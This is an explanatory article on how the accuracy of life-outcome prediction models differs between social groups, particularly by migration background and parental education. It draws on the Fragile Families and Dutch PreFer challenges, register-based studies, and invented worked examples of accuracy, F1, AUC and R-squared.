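# Why algorithms predict life outcomes better for some social groups than others: migration background and parental status

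## What it means for one group to be easier to predict than another

Researchers and public bodies use statistical models to forecast life outcomes, such as whether a pupil will finish school, whether a job seeker will find work within the year, what someone will earn at 35 and how long they will live. Employment offices, lenders and student-finance agencies use these forecasts to decide whom to help, lend to or check. Social scientists use them to study how much family background matters in a society. If a model can forecast adults' incomes from the families they grew up in, background probably matters a lot. In both cases, the same model often forecasts better for some social groups than for others.

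Suppose a model uses young adults' school marks, address and family circumstances at 18 to estimate their chance of being unemployed at 25. One group has parents born in the country, and the other has parents who immigrated. Seven years later, a researcher compares the forecasts with what happened and finds more mistakes among the children of immigrants.

An *accuracy gap* is the difference between two groups in how well the same model predicts them. If a model predicts unemployment less accurately for children of immigrants, their lives may be harder to predict, but the gap can reverse when the researcher measures error another way. It also depends on how common unemployment is in each group, who counts as a child of immigrants, and how many people the researcher tested. An accuracy gap therefore means little unless we know which measure was used. *Predictability* is how closely the best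 available model's forecasts match what happens to people whose data weren't used to build it, and it depends on the data and the measure as well as on the people.

### Training and testing

Researchers train an algorithm on the records of people whose outcomes they already know. The algorithm searches these records for patterns that go with the outcome. It may be a simple regression or something more flexible, such as a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Training produces a rule that turns a new person's record into a number, such as a 30 percent chance of unemployment. A flexible rule also picks up chance patterns in the training data, so its accuracy for the people in that data is weak evidence that it will predict well for others. Researchers therefore test the rule on other people, whose outcomes they withheld during training.

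Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on a large scale in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave research teams survey data on 4,242 American families from a child's birth to age 9, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams predicted the outcomes for the other half, and the organisers scored 160 entries on families whose outcomes no team had seen. Accuracy was low for all six outcomes. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large for families who experienced the event and small for the others, which is expected when an event is rare and a model gives nearly everyone a low risk. A group in which the event is more common will therefore contain more large errors, even if the model ranks its members by risk just as well.

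### Who belongs to which group

Migration background usually means being born abroad or having one or two parents born abroad, but national statistics offices define it differently. Germany has two official definitions. In *Well over one in four people in Germany had a migrant background* (2022), Destatis, the country's statistical office, counts anyone who did not acquire German citizenship by birth or has at least one parent who did not. The newer concept of "immigration history", in Destatis' *17.3% of Germany's population has immigrated since 1950* (2023), requires that a person or both of their parents immigrated since 1950. The Federal Agency for Civic Education compares the two using 2023 data in *Vergleich der Konzepte "Einwanderungsgeschichte" und "Migrationshintergrund"* (2025). The German-born part of the group falls from 8.8 million under the old definition to 5.0 million under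 the new one, mostly because the new one excludes people with only one immigrant parent.

Austria also requires two foreign-born parents for a migration background, according to Statistics Austria's *Population in private households by foreign background*. The Dutch statistical office, CBS, dropped the term "migration background" in 2022 and now classifies residents by their own country of birth and then by their parents'. CBS's *The new classification in figures* lists 138,000 residents born abroad to two Netherlands-born parents, who previously had no migration background and now count as migrants.

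These choices change the make-up of a group as well as its size. Of the 2 million Netherlands-born people with at least one foreign-born parent, 30 percent have origins elsewhere in Europe, compared with 13 percent of those with two foreign-born parents. A Dutch study that included only people with two foreign-born parents would test its model on a group with a much larger share of people of Moroccan and Turkish origin.

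Parental socioeconomic status (parental SES) can also mean different things: the parents' education, income, wealth or occupation, or an index that combines them. These measures often diverge. For example, immigrant parents who trained as engineers but now drive taxis rank high on education and low on income. A finding about children of low-income parents does not automatically hold for children of parents with little schooling, and findings about either group are not findings about migration background.

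### One model, two base rates

As an invented example, suppose each of the two groups has 1,000 members. At age 25, 100 of the people with native-born parents and 300 of those with immigrant parents are unemployed. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who experience the outcome, here 10 percent and 30 percent. In both groups, the model flags 60 percent of the people who will be unemployed and does not flag 90 percent of the others.

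| | Native-born parents | Immigrant parents |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed and flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Unemployed but missed | 40 | 120 |
| Not unemployed but flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Not unemployed and cleared | 810 | 630 |
| False negative rate: missed, out of all unemployed | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate: flagged, out of all not unemployed | 10% | 10% |
| Recall: flagged, out of all unemployed | 60% | 60% |
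| Accuracy: correct classifications, out of everyone | 87% | 81% |
| Precision: unemployed, out of all flagged | 40% | 72% |
| F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The children of immigrants are harder to predict when measured by accuracy, but easier when measured by precision and F1. The two error rates are the same for both groups.

The accuracy figures make the model look better than it is. A rule that flagged nobody would be correct for about 90 percent of people with native-born parents, compared with 87 percent for the model, and for about 70 percent of people with immigrant parents, compared with 81 percent for the model. So the model does worse than this simple rule in the group where its accuracy is higher.

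F1 ignores correct predictions that the event won't happen, so its value depends on which outcome the researcher calls the event. If "not unemployed" is the event instead, the same forecasts give an F1 of 0.93 for the children of natives and 0.87 for the children of immigrants, which reverses the ranking of the two groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 measures against two criteria for a sound measure, and F1 was the only one to fail both.

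The error rates in this example are the same for both groups because each is calculated only among people with the outcome or only among people without it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use the term label shift for this situation, in which the base rate differs but people with the same outcome have the same mix of characteristics in both groups. Real groups seldom differ only in this way. The paper also shows more generally that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across groups whose characteristics or base rates differ, so a gap alone does not prove a fault in the model. Equal error rates also do not make a flag equally reliable for both groups. In this example, the flag is correct for 72 percent of flagged people with immigrant parents and 40 percent of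 those with native-born parents. This tension between equal error rates and equal reliability is behind much of the later dispute over fairness.

Two models can match on both error rates and still be wrong about quite different people, as the Computing Community Consortium pointed out in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019).

### Measures that use the probabilities

All the figures in the table depend on a chosen threshold, the probability above which a person counts as high risk. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a study of warnings about students, computes F1 at a threshold of 50 percent. Van Calster and colleagues cite 10 percent as a common recommendation for a model that helps surgeons judge ovarian tumours, since missing a cancer is much worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. Other measures need no threshold because they use the probabilities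 themselves.

The *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so dividing them all by 100 leaves it unchanged.

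*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. Among people with a predicted risk of 30 percent, the outcome should happen to 30 percent. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. When researchers tested the ovarian tumour model on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23 percent more cancers than its probabilities implied.

The *Brier score* is sensitive to both faults. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The score also depends on the base rate. A model that gave everyone their group's base rate would score 0.09 at a base rate of 10 percent and 0.21 at 30 percent. Compared directly, those scores would make the children of natives look more than twice as predictable. The scaled Brier score removes most of this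 problem. It is 1 minus the model's score divided by the base-rate model's score, so the base-rate model scores zero in both groups.

The same model shows that two groups can differ in their average outcomes without one being easier to predict than the other. Its AUC is 0.66 for the two groups together, because it gives every child of immigrants a higher predicted risk of unemployment than every child of natives, and the children of immigrants are more often unemployed. Within either group, it gives everyone the same predicted risk, so its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

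Two groups can also have the same average outcome but differ greatly in predictability. Imagine two groups in which 30 percent of people end up unemployed. In the first, nothing in the records distinguishes one person from another, so a model can do no better than assign everyone a 30 percent risk. In the second, the records can be used to identify a third of the people as having an 80 percent risk, while the rest have a 5 percent risk. Both models are calibrated, but the first has an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.21, while the second has an AUC of about 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.085.

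### R-squared and the choice of reference

For outcomes such as income or school grades, which are amounts, researchers usually report *out-of-sample* $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the model}}{\text{mean squared error of a reference guess}}$$

The reference guess is an average, the same number for everybody. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Salganik and colleagues used the mean of the training data as the reference. In *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) treat the statistic as a comparison between the elaborate model and the average, and show that the error of the average can be calculated from either the training data or the test data.

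Calculating $R^2$ for one group within a larger sample also requires choosing whether to compare the model's predictions with that group's average or with the average of everyone. This choice can make a large difference. Suppose people with immigrant parents make up a tenth of a sample and earn 20,000 euros on average, the others earn 40,000 on average, and incomes within each group have a standard deviation of 10,000. With incomes measured in thousands of euros, the variance within each group is 100. Suppose also that the model is equally accurate for both groups, with a mean squared error of 90 in each.

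Measured against each group's own mean, $R^2$ is 1 − 90/100, or 0.10, in both groups. The mean of the whole sample is 38,000 euros, which is a poor guess for the minority and a good one for the majority. Measured against that mean, the same forecasts have an $R^2$ of 0.79 for people with immigrant parents and 0.13 for the rest. The whole-sample mean gives the model credit for predicting the minority's lower average earnings, which a reader could easily mistake for accuracy about individual lives. For comparing groups, the group's own mean is usually the better reference.

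$R^2$ alone can't show which group's outcomes are predicted with less error, because it also depends on how widely outcomes vary within each group. With a mean squared error of 90, a group whose incomes have a variance of 180 has an $R^2$ of 0.50. If the variance were larger and the error stayed the same, $R^2$ would be higher. A careful comparison therefore also reports the error in euros.

How well a model predicts a group's outcomes also depends on the size of the training sample. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) distinguishes the share of variation that the predictors explain in a population, which is fixed, from the expected out-of-sample $R^2$, which is generally lower and changes with the number of people in the training sample. A low score can therefore be due to a small training sample as much as to a group whose outcomes are hard to predict.

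### When the definition of the group changes the result

Jaime and Kern (2024), in *Ethnic Classifications in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested how much the choice of group boundaries matters in practice. They used the 2018 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, to train random forests to predict four outcomes, including unemployment, high income and whether a household was paying off a loan. They then scored the same predictions under five definitions of the minority, none of which they used in training.

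Their main measure of performance by group was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of non-cases that the model clears. Guessing scores 0.5. (In the invented example above, it is 0.75 for both groups.)

| Definition (Jaime and Kern) | People in survey | Unemployed | High income | Paying off a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29,888 | 0.839 | 0.780 | 0.582 |
| Immigrants and children of immigrants | 9,985 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.552 |
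| Immigrants only | 8,154 | 0.734 | 0.716 | 0.540 |
| Any non-German citizenship, first or second | 7,423 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.533 |
| Member of a survey sample aimed at migrants | 7,259 | 0.732 | 0.746 | 0.500 |
| Non-German nationality | 6,401 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.524 |

The model predicts worse for every minority, however defined, than for the survey as a whole. For unemployment, its score is 8 points lower for immigrants and their children and more than 14 points lower for people without German nationality. The definition with the lowest score varies by outcome. For loans, the model does worst on the migrant samples, where it is no better than guessing. The "everyone" row covers all respondents, including migrants, so it is not the score for people without a migration background.

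Differences in error rates shifted more than accuracy did. In the high-income model, defining migrants by nationality instead of by the migrant samples could double the measured unfairness, so an auditor with a fixed cut-off could pass a model under one definition and fail it under the other. Jaime and Kern recommend checking fairness under both narrow and broad definitions. That seems right, since 891 people in the survey counted as migrants only because of their parents, and a check by nationality would have grouped them with the majority.

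### Small groups

A narrow definition also leaves fewer people to test. In the worked example, recall among people with native-born parents is 60 percent, but this is calculated from the 100 who became unemployed, and chance alone could move it by about 10 points either way. A group of 50 people with the same base rate would include five who became unemployed, and predicting one of them differently would change recall by 20 points.

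When groups are small, the measured gap in performance between them is less precise and tends to be larger than the true gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the measured variance in performance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the group estimates. One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is right 80 percent of the time in every group, so the true differences are zero. By their formula, the measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, and the measured gap between the best and worst groups will be large.

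They also tried a correction on real data, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars from 1994 US census records. Without the correction, recall appeared to differ across racial groups and across age groups with high statistical certainty. With it, the data were compatible with no difference. Some groups had too few people to tell whether the model treated them alike; the smallest racial category made up 0.9 percent of the test data.

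The difficulty grows when researchers combine characteristics. If they split 1,000 people with immigrant parents by sex and three levels of parental education, the six groups average 167 people, about 50 of them unemployed at a base rate of 30 percent. This is probably one reason so few studies measure accuracy by migration background and parental SES together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) presents a method that gives usable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25. More commonly, researchers set a minimum group size, an option in the software described in *meval* (2025), and leave smaller groups out of the evaluation, so nobody learns how well the model works for those groups.

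## How well life outcomes can be predicted at all

How much an accuracy gap between groups matters depends partly on how accurate the model is overall. A model that identifies 98 percent of future dropouts in one group and 96 percent in another works well for both. Most models of life outcomes are far less accurate, even when researchers have excellent data and strong incentives to improve them.

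### The Fragile Families Challenge

The usual starting point is the Fragile Families Challenge, the mass test that Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported in 2020. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which deliberately included many unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the mother and father at the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also tested the children's vocabulary and reading, measured their height and weight, and recorded the condition of the home and neighbourhood. By age 9, the data included 12,942 variables for each family.

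The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers split the test families into two sets. Scores on one set appeared on a public leaderboard so teams could check their progress, and the other set stayed hidden until the competition closed. Because 160 teams attempted the same task, it's hard to attribute a low score to one researcher's choices.

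The best entries reached an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for material hardship and GPA, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. At an $R^2$ of 0.2, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is only about 11 percent lower than it would be from predicting the average for everybody. At an $R^2$ of 0.05, it is 2.5 percent lower.

Salganik and colleagues also ran a simple regression with four variables that an expert picked. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9. The best entries did only somewhat better than this simple model, and many did worse, so the *prediction gap* (the difference in performance between a simple and a complex model on the same people) was small. The simple model was not accurate either. Children's average outcomes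 can differ greatly by their mother's education and marital status, even if knowing these doesn't help much in predicting how a particular child will do.

The entries also resembled one another. For every outcome, the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth, and averaging the entries did not substantially improve the predictions. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. The teams all did well on many of the same families and badly on the same few.

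The families that were hardest to predict mostly had outcomes far from average, such as a child with unusually high or low grades, and a model whose predictions stay close to the average will always do badly on them. Nobody can identify these families until the outcome is known, so they are not a social group that is harder to predict. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) describes later interviews with about 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed.

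Two objections to the Challenge remained open. About 2,100 training families is a small sample for machine learning, and the six outcomes may have been an unlucky choice.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Dutch PreFer challenge addressed sample size. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information up to the end of 2020. The researchers first used a long-running household survey. A smaller group of 12 teams then used *register data*, government administrative records that cover a whole population and can be linked across years and relatives.

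The two sources have opposite weaknesses. The survey covers people's health, values, relationships and whether they want children, but many members drop out. Of 6,877 eligible members, the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382, and they kept 395 of these for testing. The registers cover incomes, jobs, qualifications, addresses and family ties for nearly 6 million people, about 4 million of them available for training, but they don't record people's wishes, such as whether they want children.

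| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test data who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Best model: F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Best model: recall | 64% | 66% |
| Best model: precision | 55% | 91% |
| Best model: AUC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Best model: $R^2$ | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Simple demographic model: F1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intentions only: F1 | not available | 0.64 |

Among 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model identified 96 of them, missed 54, and wrongly predicted that another 79 people would have a child. It was right for about 87 percent of people, compared with 85 percent for a rule predicting that nobody would have a child.

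The best models predicted better than a simple model using age, sex, partnership, education and existing children, but the F1 scores overstate the gap. Their F1 was three times as high partly because several teams chose the threshold that maximized it, while the simple model flagged people only when their predicted probability passed 50 percent. Measures that need no threshold show a smaller improvement. On the register data, AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.89 and $R^2$ from 0.15 to 0.35.

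In the survey, predictions depended mostly on one variable, whether and when people hoped to have a child. A model that used only this variable had an F1 score of 0.64, and just 38 percent of the submitted models beat it. When Sivak and colleagues removed the questions about intentions from the winning model, its F1 score fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

Part of the survey's lead over the registers comes from its higher base rate, which raises F1. After the organisers reduced the share of births to 15 percent in both the training and the test data, the survey model scored 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69), which is not clearly better than the register model's 0.59. But the survey model did better when they compared the two models on the same survey members. Its mean squared error was 0.09, against 0.12 for the register model, which had four million records but no information about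 what people wanted.

### Newer algorithms and more data

The winning entries in both parts of PreFer used gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One team instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. Another team turned the records into short biographies and fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict births from them. Both models reached an F1 of 0.57.

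Each biography given to the language model included a phrase stating the probability that a tree model had already calculated for that person. The team attributes the language model's score mainly to that phrase, and the model did worse without it in the team's own tests. The score is therefore weak evidence that a language model can predict outcomes from a written biography as well as a tree model can from a table. It is also weak evidence that language models can't do this, because limits on computing time kept each biography to about three pages, and the challenge closed in October 2024, too early to test the much stronger models available now.

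To find out whether more data would help, Sivak and colleagues drew *learning curves*. They retrained the winning models on larger and larger samples and tested each version on the same people. With a training sample as small as the survey's, the register model had an F1 of 0.50. It improved up to about 100,000 people and gained very little from the remaining millions. The survey model's gains shrank after about 1,000 people, but its curve stops at 1,688, so we don't know how well a model trained on a survey of 50,000 would predict.

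These curves describe the whole population. A group that makes up 1 percent of the population contributes only about 1,000 people to a sample of 100,000, so predictions for that group could keep improving long after the overall curve has gone flat. A flat overall curve is therefore not a reason to stop collecting data on minorities.

The top five register models also all missed the same 21 percent of people who had a child. Timing explains some of these shared errors. The winning model correctly predicted births in early 2021 much more often than births in late 2023, when people's circumstances had had longer to change. Someone who was single in December 2020 and a parent three years later may be an ordinary case whose circumstances changed after the data ended.

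### A ceiling set by biology

Births are well suited to this kind of research because medical researchers know a good deal about the role of chance in conception. If two couples of the same age start trying on the same day, one may conceive in the first month and the other in the thirtieth. Sivak and colleagues used this knowledge to estimate how accurately a model could predict births if it had all the relevant information except the outcome of chance events.

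The simulation uses an artificial population built from the real answers of 1,231 women in the survey, keeping each woman's age, whether she had a partner, and whether she wanted a child within three years. Apart from these characteristics, only chance affects the outcome. A woman with a partner who wants a child tries to conceive every month. Her chance of conceiving depends on her age and a randomly drawn level of fertility, and another random draw determines whether the pregnancy ends in a live birth. Women without a partner have no children. Women with a partner who don't want a child have one only if contraception fails, which happens at random.

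Sivak and colleagues then trained a simple model on part of this population and tested it on the rest. The model had all three facts that matter, so its remaining errors came from chance. The highest achievable F1 depends heavily on the share of births that result from failed contraception, which nobody knows exactly. If the share is 1 percent, the highest F1 is about 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17 percent, the estimated share of all births in the Netherlands that are unplanned, the highest F1 is 0.86 for the survey and 0.88 for the registers.

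The best real models score 0.76 and 0.59, well below either figure, but better data might not close the whole gap. The simulation leaves out women who change their minds, lose a partner or put off trying for a child because of a new job, often for reasons that no record from 2020 could contain. Sivak and colleagues therefore think the true limit is probably lower. They also note that it could be higher, because some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between women of the same age, may be partly genetic and so predictable in principle. The safest reading is that chance in conception and pregnancy is enough to rule out perfect prediction, and that chance in the rest of life lowers the limit further by an unknown amount. Researchers have no comparable medical knowledge from which to simulate luck in employment or school grades.

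### Hundreds of outcomes

The six outcomes in the original Challenge may have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same Fragile Families data, from birth to age 9, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to whether the child eats breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

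With so many models, one will look good by luck. To prevent this, the researchers divided the families into five parts. They chose the best model using four parts, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test. They used 2,121 families, half of those available, and set the rest aside for a final check. The new study covers five of the Challenge's six outcomes, and for all five the Challenge's winning score lies within the new study's margin of error.

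The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and 31 percent of the outcomes had an $R^2$ of zero or lower. The table shows a selection of outcomes, with the score of a regression on just one variable for comparison.

| Outcome at age 15 (Cantrell and colleagues) | Best procedure, $R^2$ | One variable, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's measured height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
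| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Household received food stamps in the past year | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Child has been suspended or expelled | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Caregiver worked for pay last week | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Child's GPA | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Police have stopped the child | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Eviction | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Child protective services contacted the caregiver | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Family stayed in a shelter or a place not meant for housing | −0.07 | −0.01 |

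The ten most predictable outcomes are measures of height, weight and skin colour, plus the caregiver's marriage and household income. Many of these change slowly, so an earlier measurement predicts them well. The complex procedure predicts height better than the simple one-variable model does, but a regression on two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age 9, matches its score of 0.62.

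The prediction gap, which Cantrell and colleagues call skill, had a median of 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, it was only 0.06. In 31 percent of cases, the single variable predicted better than the model selected through thousands of trials, because in a sample this small, the model that performs best in one round is often outperformed in the next.

Outcomes about parents were easier to predict than outcomes about children, with a median $R^2$ of 0.11 against 0.02. The interviewers had asked the parents some of the same questions before, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, which remained among questions that were new at age 15. The reason may be that adults' lives are more settled than teenagers', although the study can't establish that.

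A model with a low $R^2$ can still be useful. Suppose 5 percent of families will be evicted, and a model flags a tenth of families whose risk is 25 percent, while the rest have a risk just under 3 percent. The $R^2$ would be only about 0.09, but half of all evictions would be among the flagged families, which could make the model valuable to an agency with limited money for rent support. The model would be a poor basis for a penalty, because three out of four flagged families would not be evicted.

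American agencies already use predictive models in child protection and criminal justice. Cantrell and colleagues compare their study with these systems but did not test any of them. The Fragile Families sample includes many low-income and minority families, who are also overrepresented in the agencies' caseloads. Agencies often have many more cases to learn from, can tailor a model to a single outcome, and may need to predict only weeks or months ahead instead of six years, all of which should help them. But they usually know less about each family, and they must apply patterns from past cases to future ones, while the researchers trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years. The study's low scores therefore don't show that deployed models fail, but they are a good reason to demand evidence that those models work.

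The study also left out newer methods, including language models and models pre-trained on many different data tables. These might raise the scores, though PreFer gives some reason to doubt that the choice of algorithm was the main limit on them.

### Errors in every group

When a model's overall accuracy is this modest, it will make many errors in every sizeable group. For $R^2$ the limit is easy to work out. If the score for each group uses the same reference guess, the overall score is a weighted average:

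$$R^2 = \sum_g w_g R^2_g$$

Here $R^2_g$ is the score for group $g$, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the reference guess's squared error. If an outcome has an overall $R^2$ of 0.05 and a group accounts for a fifth of the reference error, the group's $R^2$ can't exceed 0.25 unless the model does worse than the reference guess for everyone else. A very small group could still score high, so the rule limits scores more tightly for large minorities than for tiny ones.

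The PreFer figures lead to a similar conclusion about missed cases. A model with an overall recall of 64 percent might find 54 percent of the births in a group that accounts for a tenth of all births, and 65 percent of the births among everyone else. That gap is substantial and worth fixing, but if recall in the smaller group rose to 65 percent, the model would still miss more than a third of the births in both groups.

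None of these findings show which groups' outcomes the models predict less accurately. Cantrell and colleagues break their results down by type of outcome, but not by type of family. Sivak and colleagues suggest that migrants' outcomes may be harder to predict because information such as their education is missing more often, but they give no accuracy figures for migrants to support this.

PreFer's data could supply such figures, since the Dutch registers record the migration status of residents and their parents. But the organisers excluded 213,849 people who no longer lived in the Netherlands at the end of 2023, because they could not be sure whether these people had had a child. Immigrants are probably overrepresented among them, so the results would describe the immigrants who stayed.

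## Employment and income by family background

In *The (Un)Predictability of Early (Un)Employment*, Sanni Kuikka (2026) used Finland's population registers to compare how well models predict long-term employment and unemployment early in working life for Finns grouped by their parents' education, not by migration background. The study used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability. It also used tree-based models, which can pick up combinations of predictors, for example if poor school marks matter more in towns with few jobs.

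The tree-based models predicted better, but no model was very accurate for unemployed people, even after accounting for how common unemployment was. The models misclassified most unemployed people, and their overall accuracy came from correct predictions for employed people.

Kuikka found that outcomes were harder to predict overall for people whose parents had little education than for people whose parents had a middle or high level. However, the models predicted unemployment slightly better for the group with less educated parents.

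An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model sorts people from two family backgrounds, 1,000 in each group, into three levels of risk and flags anyone whose risk of long-term unemployment is above 50 percent. The predicted risks are correct in both groups. At the highest level, the predicted risk is 60 percent, and 60 percent of the people at that level in each group do become long-term unemployed.

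| | More educated parents | Less educated parents |
|---|---|---|
| People at 5 percent risk | 900 | 800 |
| People at 20 percent risk | 70 | 150 |
| People at 60 percent risk (flagged) | 30 | 50 |
| Become unemployed | 77 | 100 |
| Unemployed and flagged | 18 | 30 |
| Recall | 23% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 91.0% |

The model is less accurate overall for people with less educated parents because more of them have a risk of unemployment well above zero, and models misclassify such people most often. It also identifies a larger share of the unemployed in this group because more of them have risks high enough to cross the threshold. Predicting that nobody would be unemployed would be correct for 92.3 percent of people with more educated parents and 90.0 percent of those with less educated parents, so nearly all of the model's accuracy comes from people who were unlikely to be unemployed.

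Kuikka's two results could therefore come from a difference in how risk is distributed, even if the model judges both groups' risks equally well. They could also have other causes, such as missing information about one group. The second result, which slightly favours the children of less educated parents, matters more for an employment office that wants to find future unemployed people early. Neither result is about children of low-income parents or children of immigrants.

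### The people at highest risk

A model can miss most of the unemployed and still be right about the people it ranks as most at risk. Castro, Kim and colleagues (2026) show this in *Predicting Labor Force Types*, using an American survey that has followed people born between 1957 and 1964 since 1979. The researchers used its weekly employment records to describe each person's working life from age 30 to 50.

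Castro and colleagues first sorted 8,413 respondents by the share of time they spent in work. People who were always employed or always out of work were easy to place. For the rest, the researchers used k-means clustering, which groups people with similar histories. About 78 percent of the population was strongly attached to the labour market. The other 22 percent belonged to clusters that spent at least 40 percent of the time without a job. The researchers then tried to predict who would be in this weakly attached group, using only information from before age 30.

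They judged the models by precision among the 5 percent of people with the highest predicted risk. They chose this measure because a costly programme would have places for only a few people, so its organisers need to know how many of those few would really have had trouble staying in work.

| Information used (Castro and colleagues) | Precision, men | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed demographic characteristics | 27% | 28% |
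| Also circumstances up to age 22 | 55% | 57% |
| Also health and work through the twenties | about 70% | about 70% |

In the whole population, 22 percent of people are weakly attached, and with demographic characteristics alone, the model hardly identifies them better than random selection would. By the end of people's twenties, about 70 percent of those it picks are weakly attached, but it picks only a small group. If it flags 5 percent of the population and 70 percent of the flags are right, it finds only about 16 percent of all weakly attached people. Castro and colleagues conclude that weak attachment is predictable among the people most at risk but not across the whole population.

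The model's precision is nearly equal for men and women, but this is a smaller improvement over chance for women. Women are overrepresented among people weakly attached to the labor market, so picking women at random would identify weakly attached people more often than picking men at random.

The most useful predictors were early health problems and early work history, including occupation and industry. Family background, education and test scores were relatively weak. This gives some reason to doubt that more detail about the parents would have much improved the Finnish model, although the two studies cover different countries, generations and outcomes. In the American survey, the researchers dropped 1,091 respondents who had gone five consecutive years without an interview, 868 of whom had left the survey or stopped answering for long periods. If people with disrupted lives are harder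 to keep in a survey, the remaining sample probably makes working lives look somewhat more orderly than they are.

### The gap in the evidence on migration background

No published study of Nordic or Dutch registers seems to report how accurately a model predicts employment or income for people with different migration backgrounds, or for groups defined by both migration background and parental SES. The Swedish, Finnish and Dutch registers contain the data for such a study.

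A study comparing the predictability of life outcomes by migration background would most likely come from the Swedish project "Understanding society through register-based machine learning". Maria Brandén, a sociologist who studies how segregation affects people's life chances, leads the project. According to Linköping University's staff page *Maria Brandén*, it is about what machine learning and register data can teach researchers about social inequality. Kuikka is also affiliated with the project, and Stockholm University's profile *Sanni Kuikka* describes a dissertation on the predictability of life outcomes. Neither page lists a comparison by migration background among its publications.

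In *Inequality of Opportunity in Education, Occupation, Income, and Wealth*, Kuikka and Thaning (2024) estimate how much of the inequality in these four outcomes in Sweden comes from the circumstances in which people grew up. They use machine learning on measured circumstances, such as the parents' position, the school and the neighbourhood, to get a lower bound, because no register contains everything about a childhood. Comparisons between siblings give an upper bound, because siblings share much that nobody has recorded. Both bounds describe Swedish society as a whole, and estimating them doesn't require measuring separately how well the model predicts outcomes for children of immigrants.

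The closest evidence on migration background and parental income together is about the spread of incomes. *The Intergenerational Mobility of Immigrants and the Native-Born* (Bolotnyy and Bratu, 2019) compared immigrant children in Sweden with native-born Swedes whose parents had the same income. The two groups had similar average incomes as adults. But among those from poor families, the immigrant children were more likely both to reach the top of the income distribution and to stay at the bottom. Among those from rich families, the immigrant children were more likely to fall to the bottom.

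A model that uses only parents' income makes larger errors for a group whose incomes vary more, even if the groups have the same average. Suppose, to simplify, that adults end up at income rank 10, 50 or 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Among natives from poor families, 30 percent are at the lowest rank, 60 percent at the middle one and 10 percent at the highest. Among immigrant children from equally poor families, the shares are 35, 50 and 15 percent. The average rank is 42 in both groups, so a model that predicts 42 for everyone is right on average for both. Its typical error is 24 ranks for the natives and 27 for the immigrants.

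The average predictions in this example would be correct, so the accuracy gap shows up only when someone measures the errors for individuals. It would appear in any model that used parental income alone, however much data the model was trained on. Bolotnyy and Bratu didn't test a predictive model, though. A model that also used the parents' education and country of birth might distinguish the immigrant children who will rise from those who won't, which would narrow the gap.

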